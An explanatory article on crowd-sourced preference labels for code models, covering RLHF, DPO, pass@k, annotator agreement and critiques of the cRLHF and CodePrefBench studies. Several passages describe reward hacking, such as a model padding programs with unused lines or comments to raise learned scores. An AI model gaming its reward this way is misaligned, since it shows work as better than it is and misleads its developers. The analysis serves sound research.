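# Crowd-sourced human preference labels for training code-generating language models

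## How human judgements become a training signal for code models

A large language model learns to write code in two stages. Its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text and source code, which gives it a broad knowledge of programming, including bad practices. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller amount of data that shapes its output. This data can include human judgements. People compare programs that the model has written, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

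Annotators may be students, paid engineers, volunteers or ordinary users of a coding tool. They most often give a preference label, a judgement that one of two pieces of code is better, sometimes with a strength ("slightly", "much"). Some projects instead ask for line labels, which mark single lines as correct or wrong. Annotators make mistakes and disagree with each other, and how much damage this does depends on how training uses the labels.

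### From two programs to a tuned model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they tune the first model to score well with the reward model.

A user might ask a model for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list of email addresses and keeps the original order. The model generates text with some randomness, so sampling it twice can produce two different programs.

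```python
# Program A
def dedupe(emails):
    return list(set(emails))

# Program B
def dedupe(emails):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(emails))
```

Suppose an annotator compares two Python programs that remove duplicates from a list. Program A uses a set, which has no guaranteed order, and program B uses a dictionary, which keeps its keys in the order they were added. The annotator picks B because it preserves the order of the list. The dataset then stores the request, both programs, and the annotator's choice, but the simplest datasets do not store the reason for it.

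Collecting such records one pair at a time is slow, so OpenAI collected rankings for its InstructGPT models instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes about 40 contractors who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, mostly for ordinary text tasks. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but these are not independent judgements. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep all the pairs from each prompt together.

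The reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-following model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score. To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It takes the chance that an annotator prefers B to A to be a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

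Only the difference matters. Adding five to every score changes nothing. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising this loss for each pair:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the half-trained reward model gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers B is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. The loss on this pair is −log 0.69, about 0.37. If further training widens the gap to 2.0, the predicted chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If the annotator had clicked on A by mistake, the loss at the original scores would have been 1.17, and training would have raised A's score relative to B's.

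The same formula turns disagreement into scores. If 69 out of 100 annotators choose B, the best-fitting gap between the two programs' scores is 0.8. If 95 do, it is about 2.9. The reward model can represent a split vote only as a small gap, so it scores the two programs as nearly equal in quality whether the annotators made mistakes or had different tastes.

The last step is tuning, and the standard algorithm for it is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The code model writes a program, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes that program more likely if the score was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. This repeats over many thousands of requests, and no person needs to look at the new programs.

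Left alone, this would go wrong, because the reward model is only accurate on programs similar to those that annotators compared. If they happened to favour commented code, the code model could collect higher and higher scores by commenting every line. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, call this reward hacking and list it among the field's persistent problems. The usual remedy goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019): subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a program y written in answer to a request x, PPO maximises the average of

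$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability that the tuned model gives to the program, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets how strict the penalty is. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With β at 0.1, a program that has become ten times as likely costs 0.23 points of score. PPO also limits the size of each update by its own mechanism, but Lambert notes that language-model runs often take one step per batch, in which case that mechanism never comes into play and the penalty does the restraining.

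There is a way to skip the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution: the best tuned model takes the starting model's probability for each program, multiplies it by e^(score/β), and rescales so that everything sums to one. In the example, with a score gap of 0.8 and β at 0.1, the odds of writing B rather than A rise by a factor of e^8, about 3,000. (That is less dramatic than it sounds. A program's probability is a product over all its tokens, and in a program of ordinary length small shifts multiply up.)

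Now run this backwards. If a score gap fixes a change in odds, then a change in odds implies a score gap, and the code model can serve as its own reward model. Putting the implied gap into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_0(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_0(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

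Each update raises the probability of the chosen program and lowers that of the rejected one, with a bigger step when the model's ranking disagrees with the label. A mislabelled pair can therefore cause a large update in the wrong direction when the model had ranked the two programs correctly.

DPO is much simpler to run and does not need to score new samples during training. However, it learns only from a fixed set of pairs, while PPO can score new outputs as the model changes. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to six billion parameters, so their results are only indirect evidence about code. Lambert says DPO solves the same optimisation problem with fewer components, but judges that reinforcement learning methods "continue to win out".

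### What tests can settle and what they cannot

Unlike most writing, code can often be checked for correctness by running it. A unit test calls a function with a known input and compares the result with the expected output. Program A would almost certainly fail such a test if the input were a list of twenty addresses.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made this the normal way to evaluate code models. Earlier work had mostly measured how closely a program's text resembled a reference solution. They showed that programs which were definitely wrong often scored higher on resemblance than programs which were right. In its place they built HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with 7.7 tests each on average, and reported pass@k: the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. To estimate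 it, generate n programs for a problem (they used 200), count the number c that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n are all failures. If 3 out of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, gives 0.83, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

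The pass rate depends heavily on k, the number of samples allowed per problem. Three of their example problems had single-sample pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 with their largest model. Even at 0.005, a hundred attempts would produce a working program about 39% of the time. This matters for preference labels because fine-tuning that improves a model's typical output can raise pass@1 without enabling it to solve any new problems in a hundred tries. HumanEval also has little room left to measure improvement. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces pass@1 on it from 3.6% for an early model to 95.1%.

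Code can pass its tests without being good code. Lambert illustrates test-based rewards with a function that computes Fibonacci numbers by calling itself twice, and three tests that go no higher than the tenth number. The function passes and earns the full reward, but it would make about 40 billion calls to compute the fiftieth number. A fourth test with a time limit would catch this, but only if someone thought to write it. Other qualities have no obvious test, such as whether the code is readable, whether its design will survive the next change to the program, or whether the web page it draws looks right.

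Requests can also be unclear. The one above does not specify whether Ann@example.org and ann@example.org are duplicates. Whoever writes the tests must decide, and an annotator who compares two programs decides too, probably without noticing. The InstructGPT researchers worried about this problem because their annotators had not written the prompts and could only guess what the user had meant.

Human judgement is most useful for code that tests cannot adequately assess, but it is expensive there. RLHF relies on it being far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, and this advantage is smaller for code. If two programs differ by one function call, an annotator has to know what that call does or run both programs on a well-chosen input. Properly comparing a pair of hundred-line programs may take longer than writing a short function. Skilled annotators are also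 scarce, and Lambert reports that buyers of coding labels must book them weeks ahead.

### Why annotators disagree

Some inconsistency among annotators is normal. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test and had detailed instructions and a chat room for questions. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Agreement rates like these reflect several factors, three of which need separate treatment.

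Slips are random errors; a tired annotator might read too fast or click on the wrong side, for example. A second look would usually correct them, and so would having more annotators label the same item, because independent slips tend to cancel out in a vote.

Lack of skill, by contrast, causes consistent errors. An annotator who does not know that sets lose their order will pick program A because it seems shorter and cleaner, and will pick it again next week. If most of the annotators share this gap, a majority vote will select the wrong program with high agreement. The remedy is to find annotators who know more or to let annotators run the code.

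Real differences of taste are not errors. For example, program B and a six-line loop that remembers each address it has seen are both correct. Some experienced programmers prefer the one-liner and others prefer the loop, which a beginner could follow, and each would give the same answer tomorrow. Strictly, label noise means labels that differ from what a careful, competent judge would give to the same question, because of slips or lack of skill. On a matter of taste, two such judges can disagree, and a majority vote discards an honest minority opinion.

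Projects have a few tools for telling these apart. One is the honeypot question, a task with a known answer, mixed in unannounced with the real ones. Program A against program B would make a decent one. The share of honeypots that an annotator gets right estimates annotator reliability, the probability that this person's label is right. The estimate is rough when there are few honeypots. For example, 18 right out of 20 is compatible with a true reliability from about 0.7 to almost 1. Honeypots also can't measure reliability on questions of taste, which have no known answer.

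Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears, such as on the left. Lambert notes that the way an interface displays choices affects preferences. Researchers can check for position bias by showing some pairs twice with the sides swapped. If the software assigns sides at random, the bias only adds noise, since the reward model isn't given the programs' positions. But if one model's output always appears first, the bias can make the labels falsely favour that model.

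Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance alone would produce. Suppose they compare the same 100 pairs, and both lean towards the program on the left:

| | Annotator 2 picks left | Annotator 2 picks right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 picks left | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Annotator 1 picks right | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 pairs. But two people who picked left 70% and 75% of the time without reading any code would agree on 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 60% of the pairs anyway. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could have been:

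$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each pick either side half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so raw agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5. On the same assumption, the 72.6% agreement in the InstructGPT work corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. The common labels for intermediate values, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60, are conventions with no evidence behind them. Kappa also doesn't measure whether annotators are right, since two beginners who choose the same wrong program in every pair agree perfectly.

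### Human labels in 2026

When a machine can check whether code is correct, developers now take much of the training signal from running tests, usually with a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty when training this way, partly because test-based rewards are harder to game than learned ones. For preferences, the cheaper alternative to human labels is a model judge, a language model asked to choose the better of two outputs. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. However, *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that model judges could accept an incorrect program as correct if it was padded to look more complex.

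Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" and machine preferences as low-noise and high-bias. For code, "low-bias" seems too generous to human data, because a group of annotators can easily share a misunderstanding. Still, the leading companies treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and they do not publish how they balance it against machine labels. As of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Public evidence on human labels for code therefore comes mostly from separate datasets, experiments and voting sites, some of them very small.

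## Ten students marking code line by line: the cRLHF method and its results

*Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation* (Wong and Tan, 2025) describes one of the smallest of these experiments. Ten students marked the lines of generated programs as correct or wrong, instead of giving preference labels. Wong and Tan combined the marks into one score per program and tuned the code models directly on those scores. They call the method cRLHF, for crowd-sourced RLHF.

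Having students mark individual lines is a reasonable approach because few people can properly compare two long programs, but an ordinary student can often see that a loop starts at the wrong index. Judging whether a line is wrong also depends less on taste than judging which of two programs is better. If several students of mixed ability mark the same line, and there is some record of how often each is right, their combined verdict might come close to an expert's.

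Much of the method is simple enough to check by hand. The rule for weighing votes holds up well, but most of the work around it does not.

### Weighing each vote

Suppose three annotators look at the same line. Judging by their past answers, the first is right 60% of the time, the second 80% and the third 30%. The second marks the line as wrong and the other two mark it as correct, so it would count as correct under a majority vote.

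If the line is correct, the first and third annotators were right and the second was wrong, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036. If the line is wrong, the first and third were wrong and the second was right, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224. If correct and wrong lines are equally common to begin with, the chance that this one is correct is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.224), or about 0.14, so the majority is probably mistaken.

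To get a general rule, write p for an annotator's reliability, and let v be +1 for a vote of "correct" and −1 for a vote of "wrong". Dividing the first probability by the second gives a product with one factor per annotator, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{votes})} = \sum_i v_i \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

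The logarithm on the right is the log-odds that the annotator is correct, and it is the weight of their vote. In the example the weights are 0.41, 1.39 and −0.85. The sum is 0.41 − 1.39 − 0.85 = −1.83, and the logistic function, also used in the Bradley-Terry model, converts −1.83 back into 0.14.

The third annotator is wrong 70% of the time, so their weight is negative and their vote counts as evidence for the opposite label. Their vote for "correct" therefore lowered the line's estimated chance of being correct, which would have been 27% without it.

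*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors than this rule. The result assumes that the annotators err independently, the two answers are equally likely beforehand and the annotators' reliabilities are known. For the three annotators above, a simple majority would be right 61% of the time and the weighted vote 80%.

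The second annotator alone also achieves 80%. Her weight is larger than the other two combined, so the weighted vote always follows her, and the others only change how confident the verdict is. A crowd can beat its best member when several people are about equally good. For example, five independent annotators who are each right 70% of the time reach 84% together. But their weights are then equal, so the weighted vote is just a majority vote. Log-odds weighting may therefore be no better than a majority vote or one good annotator, depending on who is in the crowd. It would have to be compared with both to show what it adds in practice.

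Berend and Kontorovich regard independence as the only restrictive condition, since it is easy to estimate from data how common each answer is. But Wong and Tan's formula has no term for how common correct lines are. This omission matters for code because even a broken program consists mostly of correct lines. If 90% of lines are correct, the sum should start at log 9, or 2.20, instead of zero. The sum in the example then becomes 0.37, which is a 59% chance that the line is correct, so the verdict changes from incorrect to correct.

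Describing each annotator by a single number causes a related problem. If 90% of the lines are correct and reliability is the share of lines judged correctly, a student who never marks a line as wrong has a reliability of 0.9. That student's labels then count for more than those of a careful classmate at 0.8. Separate rates for missed errors and false alarms would show that the student misses every error.

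### Where the reliabilities come from

Nobody knows in advance how reliable a student is, so Wong and Tan start with honeypot questions, which have known answers. A student's estimated reliability goes up when their answer matches the known one and down when it doesn't. The change is larger when the known answer is more certain, and Wong and Tan set this certainty to 1 for honeypots.

With that value, the printed formula gives an infinite step, so one right answer would make a student always right and one wrong answer would make the student always wrong. Both cases produce infinite weights in the vote, and when two students rated as always right disagree, the sum is infinity minus infinity. The paper's worked example avoids this by moving every reliability by 0.1, which the formula does not yield, so it is unclear which rule set the weights of the ten real students.

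This would have been easy to avoid. Berend and Kontorovich work out the best weights for the case where each voter has answered m questions with known answers and got k of them right. In the simplest version, which treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible at the start, the weight is

$$w = \log \frac{k+1}{m-k+1}$$

A student with 19 right answers out of 19 would get a weight of log 20, or 3.0, equivalent to a reliability of 95%. Three classmates at 80% could still outvote this student. Using the raw share of right answers instead would give a reliability of 1 and make the weight infinite again.

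It is unclear whether the 19 honeypots Wong and Tan used were enough. Berend and Kontorovich simulated committees of five voters. In one simulation, log-odds weights calculated from raw shares became the best practical choice at about 13 known-answer questions per voter. In another, with reliabilities drawn at random, it took about 60 questions for these weights to overtake an even cruder rule (weighting each vote by the raw share minus one half), and the formula above did better than both throughout.

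The honeypots were also the first 19 questions, so they tested the students only while they were fresh. No later question had a known answer that could reveal whether a student had got bored and started clicking through.

Reliabilities keep changing after the honeypots, but from then on the method grades each student against the crowd's verdict. This works when the crowd is right, but makes the reliabilities less accurate when it is wrong. In the email example, program A used a set. Three students with reliabilities of 0.7 don't know why that is a mistake and mark the program's one line correct, while a fourth, with a reliability of 0.85, marks it wrong. The weighted vote gives the line a 69% chance of being correct.

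With steps of 0.1, as in the paper's worked example, the three students who were mistaken go up to 0.8, and the one who was right drops to 0.75. If the same misunderstanding comes up again, the same votes give a 96% chance that the line is correct. One round has turned an uncertain wrong verdict into a high-probability one and reduced the influence of the only student who could have corrected it. Students who took the same courses are quite likely to share such misunderstandings.

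### From marked lines to a reward

Once the votes on a line are in, the method calls the line correct if its estimated probability of being correct reaches a threshold, which Wong and Tan set at 0.5. The score of the program is then

$$s = \frac{c}{k}$$

where c is the number of lines judged correct and k is the number of lines in the program. (This k has nothing to do with the k in pass@k.)

Wong and Tan illustrate this with a faulty program for finding the highest common factor of two numbers. Two of its six lines are wrong, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. But for inputs 12 and 8 it returns 0 instead of 4, so a single unit test would have rejected it. Lines of code depend on each other, so the share of correct lines can overstate how well a program works.

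Partial credit can be useful when a model is weak. Such a model may fail every test on every attempt, and if all its programs get a reward of 0, the rewards provide no signal for training. A line-based score can still rank a nearly correct program above nonsense. This could help with the weakest models in this experiment, since fewer than one in fifty of their programs pass.

Dividing by the number of lines lets a program's score rise without the program improving. Adding six harmless lines to the faulty program, such as assignments to variables it never uses, would raise its score from 0.67 to 0.83, even though it would still return 0. Splitting a correct line in two also raises the score. A model could learn to exploit this flaw, which is known as reward hacking, although a short training run may not get that far. The score can also miss omissions. If a program doesn't handle an empty list,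 every line in it may still be correct, which leaves the annotator no line to mark as wrong.

Wong and Tan also capped each program at 128 tokens, perhaps a dozen lines of Python. That is short for the harder problems on LeetCode, the programming-exercise site where they got their tasks. A program cut off before its return statement could still earn the full score if none of its lines were wrong.

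The formula also discards the most useful part of a line label, its position. The students marked where the errors were, but the score reduced their marks to a fraction, so a bad first line counted the same in training as a bad last one. Penalising the tokens of the marked lines would have made better use of the students' work.

The last step is PPO, which Wong and Tan ran with a public software library and LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The score s is used directly as the reward. Wong and Tan present the absence of a reward model as an advantage, and it does remove one thing that can go wrong, but it also means that the students' labels apply only to the programs they marked, and students would have to mark every further program. The paper gives both four and ten as the number of programs for each of the 15 problems, so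 each model had between 60 and 150 scored programs, while ordinary PPO runs score many thousands.

### A version without any known answers

Wong and Tan describe a second way to find the weights, which they call an optimisation perspective. They leave its use to further work, and the reported results do not seem to depend on it. Its aim of picking out a small group of reliable annotators and ignoring the rest is sensible. The usual tool for this is an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of every weight and so tends to push the less useful ones to exactly zero. An annotator with a log-odds weight of zero has a reliability of one half, and their vote has no effect.

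Writing w for the weights and γ for the strength of the penalty, they minimise

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\sum_i v_i w_i}\right) + \gamma \sum_i |w_i|$$

This objective looks like that of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no answers. But logistic regression compares each prediction with the true answer, and this objective doesn't include whether the line was correct. It contains only the votes and the weights.

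Oddly, the first term gets smaller as the weighted vote moves towards "correct", whether or not the line is correct. The way to move it there with the least total absolute weight, u, is to give positive weights to everyone who voted "correct" and negative weights to everyone who voted "wrong", so that every vote pushes towards "correct". The problem then reduces to minimising log(1 + e^−u) + γu. For any γ below one half, the minimum lies where the line's estimated probability of being correct equals 1 − γ.

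With γ at 0.1, the method therefore gives every line a 90% probability of being correct. This holds even if all ten students mark the line as wrong, because the method then treats them as unreliable and reverses their votes. Wong and Tan's own derivation leads to the same conclusion. They convert the problem into an equivalent one with a single unknown, in which the votes appear only through their largest absolute value, which is 1 however the students voted. The penalty also doesn't single out a small group, because any division of the total weight among the students gives the same result.

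Using the honeypots would fix this problem. Multiplying each weighted vote by the known answer (+1 for a correct line, −1 for a wrong one) turns the objective into ordinary logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which might work well. Fitting the weights to many lines at once without the known answers would not fix it, because that would favour annotators who say "correct" most often.

### What the students did

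The ten students took part through a coursework assignment. Wong and Tan chose them by their earlier coursework results so that they ranged from beginners to experts. A web page showed them a problem description next to a generated program, and they marked the lines that contained errors. For each code model there were 15 LeetCode problems, which covered three difficulty levels and did not appear in the benchmarks used later.

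Wong and Tan tuned 17 models, from PolyCoder with 160 million parameters to StarCoder2 and WizardCoder with 15 billion. They tuned each model only on programs it had generated itself. The total was between 1,020 and 2,550 programs, depending on whether each model generated four or ten per problem.

Wong and Tan had also fixed the correct answers for these programs in advance, which is unusual, so they could have measured directly how often each student and the weighted vote were right. They report neither figure, nor any measure of agreement between the students. The vote weighting is supposed to improve the quality of the labels, but readers can only guess at that quality from the models' results.

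### What happened to the models

Wong and Tan tested each model before and after tuning on HumanEval and on MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a similar set of short Python tasks with 500 test problems. They generated 100 programs per problem. By 2026 both benchmarks were fairly easy, as *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) acknowledges in using them, but the older and smaller models in this experiment still had plenty of room to improve on them.

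The gains were small. The table compares the averages Wong and Tan report with averages recalculated from their results for each model, and shows how many of the 17 models improved or got worse.

| Measure | Stated average gain (points) | Recalculated | Models up | Models down | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval pass@1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| HumanEval pass@10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
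| HumanEval pass@100 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| MBPP pass@1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| MBPP pass@10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| MBPP pass@100 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 1 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so a gain of 0.2 points in pass@1 means that a model writing one program per problem solves, on average, a third of a problem more. The average gain in pass@100 is just under two problems, and the median gain is one. StarCoder2-15B, which Wong and Tan single out, went from 50.6% to 53.7% in pass@100, or from 83 problems to 88, but its pass@1 did not change.

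A few models account for most of the averages:

| Model | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | 25.6 → 25.6 | 50.6 → 53.7 | 84.2 → 84.6 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 20.2 → 19.4 | 43.3 → 50.0 | 75.6 → 76.0 |
| WizardCoder-15B | 30.1 → 30.3 | 49.4 → 49.4 | 74.4 → 74.6 |
| CodeGen2.5-7B | 21.1 → 21.2 | 46.3 → 45.7 | 70.4 → 75.6 |
| InCoder-6B | 7.0 → 8.6 | 36.6 → 36.6 | 52.6 → 57.0 |
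| InCoder-1B | 5.8 → 5.8 | 24.4 → 23.2 | 41.8 → 41.6 |
| CodeGemma-2B | 2.4 → 2.1 | 17.1 → 17.1 | 16.6 → 15.0 |
| PolyCoder-2.7B | 3.0 → 2.9 | 13.4 → 14.0 | 18.2 → 15.8 |

StarCoder2-3B accounts for over a third of the total gain in HumanEval pass@100, with 11 more problems solved, but its pass@1 fell. InCoder-6B and CodeGen2.5-7B account for all of the net gain in MBPP pass@100, while the other 15 models lost an average of 0.1 points. The largest loss was also on MBPP pass@100, where PolyCoder-2.7B solved 12 fewer of the 500 problems. CodeGemma-2B and CodeQwen1.5-7B declined on all three MBPP measures.

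*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) helps in judging whether all of these results could be chance. It calculates how large a difference on HumanEval has to be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. For two typical models that solve about half the problems, the difference has to be 11 points if the analysis ignores that both models faced the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

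Wong and Tan's pass@1 figures average over 100 attempts, so the relevant range is 2 to 4 points, and the largest gain in HumanEval pass@1 is 1.6 points. That range is probably a little too strict here, because scores near 7% fluctuate less than scores near 50%, and a lightly tuned model resembles its starting point more than it resembles a typical competing model. Even so, an average gain of 0.2 points is far too small to detect reliably in one model with 164 problems.

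The pass@100 figures are larger but also much noisier. With exactly 100 programs per problem, a problem counts as solved if a single one of them passes, and there is no averaging left to do. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a batch of 100 programs will contain a solution 63% of the time. Two batches from the same untuned model would disagree about that problem nearly half the time. (One of the published figures, 45.5% for the tuned CodeLlama-13B, doesn't correspond to any whole number of problems out of 164, so it is presumably a misprint.)

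Still, more models went up than down on every measure. If tuning had no effect and each change were a coin flip, a split at least as uneven as the 8 to 3 on HumanEval pass@1 would occur about 23% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the 10 to 2 on pass@100 about 4% of the time. The six rows of the first table are not independent evidence, because the measures overlap, but there is a hint that tuning helped slightly on average.

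If this is an improvement, it is an unusual one, because fine-tuning usually raises pass@1. Here pass@1 barely changed and pass@100 changed more, and for StarCoder2-3B the two moved in opposite directions. That would fit a model whose programs had become more varied but no better on average, so that a hundred attempts were more likely to include a correct one.

To address whether the gains could be due to chance, Wong and Tan group the models by size and report that each group improved. But grouping doesn't show how much the scores would vary between runs, and they did not repeat any training run or give confidence intervals. The gain they report for models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 0.1 points in HumanEval pass@1, also depends on including InCoder-6B in the group. The seven models that are actually below 6 billion parameters lost 0.1 points on average.

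### Low starting points

Some of the models did very badly before tuning, which is another reason for caution. CodeQwen1.5-7B solved 2.1% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, while the similarly sized DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 22.8%. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports scores between 34.1% and 78.0% for four code models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HumanEval+, a version of the benchmark with stricter tests. Those models were instruction-tuned and some were newer, so the comparison is loose. Still, a score of 2.1% suggests a mismatch between the model's output and the test set-up more than an inability to program.

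Wong and Tan explain part of this. They ran every model with the same settings for consistency, including fairly high randomness, and they warn that this may lower the scores. WizardCoder may do better when it always picks the most probable token, and InCoder may need a prompt prefix that indicates the programming language.

Some of the gains may not come from the students' feedback, because a little tuning on almost any Python exercises could fix some failures caused by writing in the wrong format or running on past the end of the function. InCoder-6B, which ran without the prefix it may need, has the largest gain of all 17 models in pass@1 on both benchmarks and in MBPP pass@10, where it rose from 27.4% to 32.8%. It may have learned something about good code from the students, but some of its gain may also come from learning that it was supposed to write Python.

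### The comparisons that are missing

The experiment only compares each model before and after tuning, so the "recent baselines" that Wong and Tan say cRLHF improves on are the same models without any tuning. The experiment includes no model tuned on the students' majority vote, on the best single student's labels, or on test results. Tests for these problems clearly exist, since LeetCode checks solutions automatically.

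Without these, the results can't show that weighting the votes, or even using the students, was worthwhile. The same PPO run with rewards from unit tests would have needed almost no labour and would have given the faulty highest-common-factor program a score of 0. A run with random scores would have revealed how much of the change came from merely training on LeetCode problems. The experiment supports only the conclusion that tuning on roughly a hundred crowd-scored programs left most models performing about as well as before, and possibly a little better when they had many attempts.

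Wong and Tan had the students' marks and an answer key, so they could have compared how often the weighted vote, a simple majority and the best student were right on the same lines. This is the most useful missing comparison, and it requires no training. Since log-odds weighting is provably the best rule under its assumptions, the comparison would mostly have tested whether those assumptions hold for students reading code, which is useful to know regardless of how the tuned models perform.

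Wong and Tan acknowledge that their human feedback data is "relatively small" and that this could have limited the improvements they observed. Skilled annotators are too hard to find to collect much more, they write, so they suggest having model judges assess and validate the generated code. They nevertheless describe the gains as "significant performance improvements across all model sizes", which their numbers don't support. More data might reveal a larger effect, but it would not fix a score that gives 0.67 to a program that returns the wrong answer.

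### Later work on the same ideas

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a larger scale or built directly on it. Its two main ideas, estimating reliability from agreement and rewarding code line by line, have appeared in later work, where machines do most of what the students did.

*ExeCRE* (2026) estimates the reliability of programs instead of people. It runs several candidate programs for the same problem on a set of inputs and gives higher reliability scores to those whose outputs agree consistently with the others' across many inputs. The method is related to the Dawid–Skene model, a classical statistical technique for annotators who make errors. ExeCRE needs no annotators, but it has the same weakness as the later stages of cRLHF, because programs that contain a mistake score higher when most of the other candidates contain it too.

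*BoostAPR* (2026) is closer to line labels. It trains a model to repair faulty programs, using one reward model for the whole repair and another for individual lines. The labels for the line-level model come mostly from stack traces, which record where a program was when it crashed. When a trace doesn't identify the faulty code, the labels come from cruder rules. In a manual check of 150 labelled passages, the labels from stack traces matched human judgement more often than those from the rules.

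People still had a small role there. When 80 carefully hand-made labels received five times the normal weight in training, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, rose from 40.7% to 42.1%. This gain may be due to chance, though it would be striking for so few labels if real. It amounts to seven tasks, or 1.4 percentage points, and by Wang's rule of thumb the standard error of such a difference is about 2.2 points.

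## Eighteen developers judging code pairs with known answers: CodePrefBench

Wong and Tan fixed the correct answers for their programs in advance but did not report how often the students matched them. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) reported this rate for software developers in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*. Their benchmark, CodePrefBench, contains 1,364 pairs of Python programs, and an automatic check had already established which program was better in 1,219 of them. The developers' labels served as a baseline for models trained on commits and critiques, and they also provide one of the few direct measurements of how accurate preference labels for code are.

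### The answer keys

The largest group, 660 pairs, tests correctness. Each pair contains a human-written reference solution and a model's program that fails the task's tests. The tasks come from versions of HumanEval and MBPP with many more tests than the originals. Another 352 pairs test efficiency. Both programs in each of these pairs are correct, and the better one executes fewer processor instructions on a demanding input.

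The remaining 207 pairs test security. They start from programs in which a static analyser, a tool that searches code for risky patterns without running it, had found a vulnerability. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each program, and Liu and colleagues ran the analyser again to confirm that the vulnerability was gone.

The answer key for correctness is the most reliable, though reference solutions have bugs too. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) audited short programs derived largely from the same two benchmarks and found that 79 of 424 programs labelled correct fail on some valid input. Many of these were Java translations with faults such as integer overflow. Such bugs probably matter little in CodePrefBench, because a reference with an obscure bug is still better than a program that fails tests the reference passes.

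The answer key for security is less reliable. *Themis* (2026), which reuses 173 of these pairs to evaluate reward models, notes that static analysers look for surface patterns and miss vulnerabilities that depend on context. They can also flag code that is harmless in context. In one pair, the answer depends on whether a program uses the old hash function SHA-1 or the newer SHA-256. That choice matters a great deal for digital signatures but hardly at all for finding duplicate photos.

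### Time and cost

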